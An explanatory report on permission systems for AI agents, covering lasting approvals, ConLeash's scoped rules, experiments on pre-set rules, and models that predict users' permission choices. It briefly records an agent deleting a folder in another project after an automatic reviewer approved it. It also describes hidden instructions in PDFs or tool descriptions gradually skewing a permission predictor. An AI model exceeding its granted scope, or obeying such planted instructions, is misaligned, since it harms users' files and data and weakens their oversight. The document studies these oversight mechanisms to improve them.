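A developer who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes herself, and switches from auto mode to Manual mode, also reactivates her old rule allowing Python commands, which auto mode had suspended. Those commands then run without being checked by her or the automatic reviewer, even though she switched to be more careful. She can prevent this by deleting the rule or by adding an ask rule for the same pattern, which takes precedence. A harness could also warn her about the broad rules when she switches.

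### The case for lasting approval

With only one-time approval, a developer would have to approve `npm test` every time the agent runs the tests. Session approval reduces the repetition, but she would still have to approve the same commands again in each new session. Ten routine commands in each of five sessions a day would produce 50 prompts about commands she has already judged. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* gives this repetition between sessions as the reason for saving approvals in Duo, though GitLab has paused the work.

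Removing these prompts may also help her notice the ones that remain, if repetition explains why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Lasting approvals would also make harmful proposals a larger share of the prompts she sees. If 1 prompt in 100 is harmful and lasting approvals remove 80 of the harmless ones, the share rises to 1 in 20. The research on visual search suggests that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

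Nobody seems to have tested whether stored approvals make users pay more attention to other prompts. The effect may be small, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

A strong argument for letting users approve routine commands permanently is that they may otherwise turn off prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, permission fatigue was pushing Gusto's engineers towards bypassing checks entirely before Gusto adopted auto mode. A permanent rule for running tests removes far less oversight than that.

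Whether a lasting approval is worthwhile depends heavily on how broad it is. Suppose an agent will run 1,000 `find` commands, of which 990 only search and 10 delete files. Each deletion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so the expected loss without prompts is $1,000. As before, a prompt costs $0.40 and the reviewer stops 17 percent of harmful actions.

| Policy | Cost of prompts | Expected loss from deletions | Total |
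|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every `find` command | $400 | $830 | $1,230 |
| Allow every `find` command | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Allow searches, prompt for deletions | $4 | $830 | $834 |

Under these assumptions, allowing everything is better overall than asking about everything, which may be why so many users write broad rules. But allowing only the searches saves nearly as much time as allowing everything and protects as well as asking about everything. Its advantage would be larger if the reviewer read each prompt more carefully when there were 10 than when there were 1,000.

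The calculation also assumes that the chance of harm stays the same over time. That is reasonable for searches, which remain harmless in a new task or a different folder. The risk of a deletion depends on which files exist that day and whether they are backed up, so the developer's approval of one log deletion is poor evidence that the next one is safe.

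## Writing narrower permissions that can be reused

The developer in the running example could use a permission that covers more than one log deletion but less than every `find` command. Written out, it might look like this:

```
Allow:    delete files
Where:    ~/projects/shop, including subfolders
Only if:  the name ends in .log
          the file hasn't changed for at least 8 days
```

Under this grant, the same cleanup would run next week without a prompt, and so would the version with a 30-day limit, which an exact-command rule would have stopped. Deleting a text file, or anything in another project, would still bring up a prompt. Because the grant describes an effect instead of a command, it would treat a deletion written in Python the same way. This requires the harness to identify which files a command deletes before the deletion becomes final.

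The grant still covers `march-outage.log`. Changing the folder to `~/projects/shop/build` would protect that file and free nearly all the space, but someone has to think of the change. In some systems the user picks a boundary from a list at the prompt, in others she writes it before the work starts, and in others a model infers it from her past answers.

### How ConLeash orders permissions

*Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a system that checks an agent's calls to tools and offers the user a list of options. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to services such as email and file storage. Harnesses often let users approve an MCP tool either once or always, regardless of what the agent does with it. If a user always allows a file-search tool while the agent is looking through a sales folder, the agent can later use it to search the user's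 whole home folder.

ConLeash gives each call four labels: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write, delete or run a program. It orders the possible values from narrow to broad. A single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole machine. The internal network is narrower than the internet, and permission to read is narrower than permission to read and write.

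A call runs without a prompt if an earlier approval is at least as broad on all four labels:

call ⊑ rule if source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊆ sensitivity′ and effects ⊆ effects′

The symbols ⊑ and ⊆ both mean "no broader than" here, and the primes mark the rule's labels. Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read non-sensitive files in the sales folder. The rule covers reading other non-sensitive files in that folder. Searching the home folder goes beyond the rule's source, and deleting a file in the sales folder goes beyond its effects, so both trigger a prompt.

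ConLeash generates the options in that prompt by loosening one part of the proposed call at a time. For a call that reads `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, it can offer to allow reading that file, everything in `lib`, or everything under `src`. It can also offer to broaden one of the other labels. The limits on the remaining parts stay in place, and ConLeash stores the user's choice as a rule.

Stored rules can overlap, so ConLeash applies the most specific ones that cover a call. If those rules conflict, or no rule covers the call, it prompts the user. Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", and later approvals cannot override them. The sensitivity label stays with data from step to step, so ConLeash would still block the email if the agent first compressed a sensitive file into an archive.

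A logic program makes these decisions and always gives the same answer for the same labels, but a language model assigns the labels and may label similar calls differently. The policy language also can't express time limits such as "allow for today", and the published examples broaden a permission by folder, not by file type. The developer could probably get a permission for deletions in `build`, but not one limited to logs of a certain age.

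### What the tests of ConLeash measured

The researchers built a benchmark around the tools of 13 MCP servers. A language model wrote 984 sequences of tool calls, totaling 3,538 steps, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Some sequences stayed within what the user had approved, while others crossed a boundary or broke a prohibition. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2 percent of steps. It let 98.3 percent of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4 percent of the calls it should have stopped.

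These figures are weak evidence of whether ConLeash prompts the user at the right moments, because the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The benchmark therefore tests whether the software follows its rules, and in particular whether the model labels calls consistently. ConLeash got every step right in 96.1 percent of sequences involving one server and 82.6 percent of those involving several.

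A second test used 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. ConLeash detected 278 (95.5 percent) of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. "Always allow" for a whole tool detected none, and Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another after auto mode approved the deletion as a local file operation.

The researchers don't treat auto mode's result as a failure, because auto mode checks for risky actions, not for actions beyond an earlier approval. Their labels mark crossings whether or not they were harmful. The 291 crossings made up a fifth of the 1,435 calls, or nearly six per session, and many may have been ordinary steps in the developers' work. The researchers report how many crossings ConLeash caught in these sessions, but not how many unnecessary prompts it would have shown.

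ConLeash also delays each call. The model takes 4.69 seconds to assign the labels and the logic program takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the paper's advertised overhead includes only the logic program. Labeling would add about two and a quarter minutes to an average session of 29 calls. The researchers expect that preparing and caching labels in advance would remove most of this delay.

### What 16 people did with narrower options

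In the user study, 16 people answered prompts for six recorded tasks, three with ConLeash and three with a conventional choice of allow, deny or always allow. In four of the tasks, the agent did something it shouldn't have, such as emailing confidential revenue data to outside contractors.

Participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the conventional prompt. Existing approvals covered 41.9 percent of tool calls under ConLeash, so those calls ran without interrupting anyone. Participants also rated both designs from 1 to 5:

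| Statement | Conventional prompt, median | ConLeash, median |
|---|---|---|
| I understood what I was authorising | 4 | 5 |
| The prompts weren't too disruptive | 3 | 4 |
| I could decide quickly | 3 | 4 |
| I felt later actions stayed within what I intended | 3 | 5 |

Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. One of the researchers moderated every session over a video call, which may have encouraged polite answers.

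The researchers argue that lasting approvals made participants safer because any call outside an approval's limits caused a new prompt. But a new prompt protects the user only if she refuses when she should. The study doesn't report the unsafe approval rate for each design, meaning the share of the agent's overreaching actions that participants approved. It also doesn't separate narrow approvals from broad ones, which matters because offering narrower options does little to protect a user who picks the broadest one to avoid further prompts.

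In three further tasks with a live agent, ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 plain-language prohibitions that participants wrote. The failures came from vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos".

### Rules written before the work starts

Yan tested whether people are better protected when they set rules in advance. Three groups in her experiment supervised the same simulated day. The 34 people in the first group approved all 18 actions by hand. For the 44 people in the second, a model approved 8 routine actions and referred the other 10 to them, including all 7 that went beyond the user's request. The 35 people in the third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

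| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.7% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | At most 97.1% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The ceiling is 97.1 percent because "never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 required actions. Yan describes completion as high in all three groups.

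In this experiment, rules written in advance did not work better than prompts at run time. People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than people who were asked to approve every action, but they blocked fewer of the actions that went too far, by an adjusted 20.1 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their blocking rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Their time savings over approving every action were too uncertain to count as an improvement.

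Most of the rules left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. The experiment is weak evidence against firm rules ("never" or "allow") because participants wrote so few of them. Firm rules applied to 46 excessive actions and blocked 31, or 67 percent.

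People who had written rules approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent for people who approved everything by hand. Some of this gap arises because the most cautious people chose "never" and so didn't see those prompts, but that can't explain all of it, because the 39.6 percent figure for blocked actions includes the ones that "never" rules stopped. Participants may have felt that their rules already protected them, or assumed that any action they were still asked about must be reasonable. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

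Chance differences between the groups may also have contributed. Nineteen of the 35 people in the rules group joined in a later recruitment round that filled only that group. However, Yan found a slightly larger gap, 25.0 points, among the people she had originally assigned at random.

None of the required actions read private data, so participants could have chosen "never" for reading it without blocking any of them, but 23 of the 35 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". If everyone had chosen "never", 36 more excessive actions would have failed, raising the share blocked from 39.6 to 54.3 percent. That is still below the 59.7 percent for people who were asked to approve each action.

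Participants couldn't know in advance that "never" would be harmless. In the other categories, "never" would also have blocked actions they wanted, such as booking a ride to the airport. The developer has the same problem with "delete something". With "never", the agent can't clean up build files; with "allow", it can delete the outage log; and with "ask", she gets the prompts she was trying to avoid.

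Writing the rules was quick. Participants spent an average of about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for setting up four rules, or roughly 8 seconds per rule. They spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, so a firm rule would save slightly more time than it took to write the first time it prevented a prompt. A more precise rule would take longer to write, but it could still save time overall within days if the agent repeats the action often.

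### Turning a sentence into an enforceable limit

A rule such as "never delete anything" also needs software that recognises which tools delete things. Yan built a classifier for this but used fixed, hand-checked categories in the experiment so that the classifier's mistakes couldn't affect the results. When she simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the classifier missed 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. She concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

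The system in *AC4A* (2026) lets users describe a permission in their own words, such as access to a calendar for July, instead of choosing from fixed categories. A model converts the description into a formal permission, which the user reviews and can change before it takes effect. This would suit the log grant, since the developer could write "delete old logs in the build folder" and check the result. But permissions can overlap, so if she later removes the grant for `build`, a forgotten one for the whole project may still allow the same deletions.

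*PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes deriving the limit from the task. A request to send Bob $100 would authorise only that transfer, not transfers in general. This avoids both prompts and rule-writing when the request is specific. But "Free up some disk space" doesn't identify any files, so the harness would have to guess which deletions the developer meant or ask her.

### Predicting the user's answer

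Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, try to spare users most of these decisions by predicting them. They studied access to personal data, such as whether an agent may give a travel tool the user's passport number, but not actions such as deleting files.

In the first part of one study, 205 online participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share in situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other topics. Each person's choices tended to be consistent across similar situations and often resembled other participants' choices. Both patterns make it possible to predict a person's choices.

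The resulting system gives a language model examples of the user's past decisions and asks the model to judge a new request. It also uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many product recommendations, to find people who made similar decisions and see what they chose.

The predictions matched participants' decisions 85.1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 66.9 percent without any history for a user, and including their decisions on one to four earlier queries improved it by 10.8 percent. When the system made only high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but this left a substantial share of requests undecided.

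Wu and colleagues also report a precision of 92.8 percent and a recall of 85.2 percent. If a positive prediction means sharing the data, 7.2 percent of the permissions the system granted were ones the user had refused, and it withheld 14.8 percent of the data the user was willing to share. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply roughly the following results for 1,000 decisions:

| | System shares | System withholds |
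|---|---|---|
| User would share | 593 | 103 |
| User would refuse | 46 | 258 |

The system would therefore override about 15 percent of the user's refusals. These errors are more serious than wrongly withholding data, because a passport number sent to a dishonest tool can't be taken back, whereas withholding a birth date might delay a booking or cause another prompt. The table also implies that users agreed to share about 70 percent of the time. Software that shared everything would therefore be right more often than this system is for a new user, where its accuracy is 66.9 percent.

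### When the past answers were careless

A model can predict a user's choices well without protecting her. Suppose a developer has approved 1,000 prompts without reading them, and 10 were for harmful actions. A model that learns to approve everything matches all 1,000 of her answers, while one that refuses only the 10 harmful actions matches 990 but protects her better.

| | Agreement with the developer | Unsafe approval rate |
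|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses only the harmful actions | 99% | 0% |

The dangerous model gets the better score because the test treats each of the user's answers as correct. A model that perfectly copied Anthropic's testers would also approve 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands. Data from similar users wouldn't correct this if those users were careless too.

Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues were answering questions about their preferences, so they probably thought more carefully than people clearing prompts to get back to work. They still often shared too much or too little. A system in everyday use would learn from less reliable answers if it counted every hurried "yes" as a preference.

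Judging such a system's safety requires correct answers that don't come from the user's habits. *Ajar* tested the predictor on AgentDojo tasks, both without a history and with one built from the benchmark's correct answers. That history contains no careless approvals, so it is an unusually favourable case.

Attackers could also try to influence the predictions. In Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, a commentator named Sathianathan warns that instructions hidden in a PDF or a tool's description could gradually change which data the system classifies as necessary, while the system appears to follow the user's preferences.

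A harness could use prediction more safely by suggesting a rule for the user to confirm. Yan gives the example of someone who keeps approving messages to one recipient. The harness could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes Hedwig, a system that learns guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. Asking for confirmation lets the user correct a bad inference, although she can approve a suggested rule as carelessly as any other prompt.

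### Comparing designs in Janus

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a single system for testing permission designs that involve the user in different ways. They implemented six designs and ran each in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts.

They report that the user's input can make an agent considerably safer and more private. In one of their examples, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. The agent may not be able to tell whether the sender is a relative, but the user probably can. They also found that help from AI can reduce the effort of deciding, that designers have to account for permission fatigue, and that no design performed best in every situation.

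One of the six designs turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. ConLeash generalises similarly but lets the user choose how broad the rule is.

Simulated users let researchers compare many designs under identical conditions and include a user who gets tired. Because the researchers have to decide how that user behaves, the results can show which designs depend heavily on attentive answers, but not how attentive real people would be with each design.

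| | Who chooses the boundary | When | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConLeash | The user, from generated options | When a call exceeds earlier approvals | More options to read at each prompt, but no prompt for 41.9% of calls |
| Yan's rules | The user, in four broad categories | Before the work starts | About 31 seconds of setup, then 10.9 prompts for 18 actions |
| Prediction by Wu and colleagues | A model, from past answers by the user and similar people | At each request for data | Few prompts once it has a history, but the user must notice its mistakes |
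| The designs in *Janus* | The user, AI or both, depending on the design | Depends on the design | Simulated users answered, so the tests didn't measure people's attention |

None of these studies shows that people choose better boundaries when they have narrower ones available. For the log deletion, prediction is the least suitable method, because a history of approving harmless deletions reveals nothing about the outage log. A rule for all deletions is too broad. Options at the prompt fit best, since the developer already has the list of files in front of her, and the harness could show what each option would cover:

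```
Delete without asking in future:
  [1] Nothing. Ask every time
  [2] Old logs in build           (2 files today, 405 MB)
  [3] Old logs anywhere in shop   (4 files today, 408 MB)
```

The counts show that the third option would free only 3 more megabytes than the second and would let the agent delete two files that the next build won't recreate.
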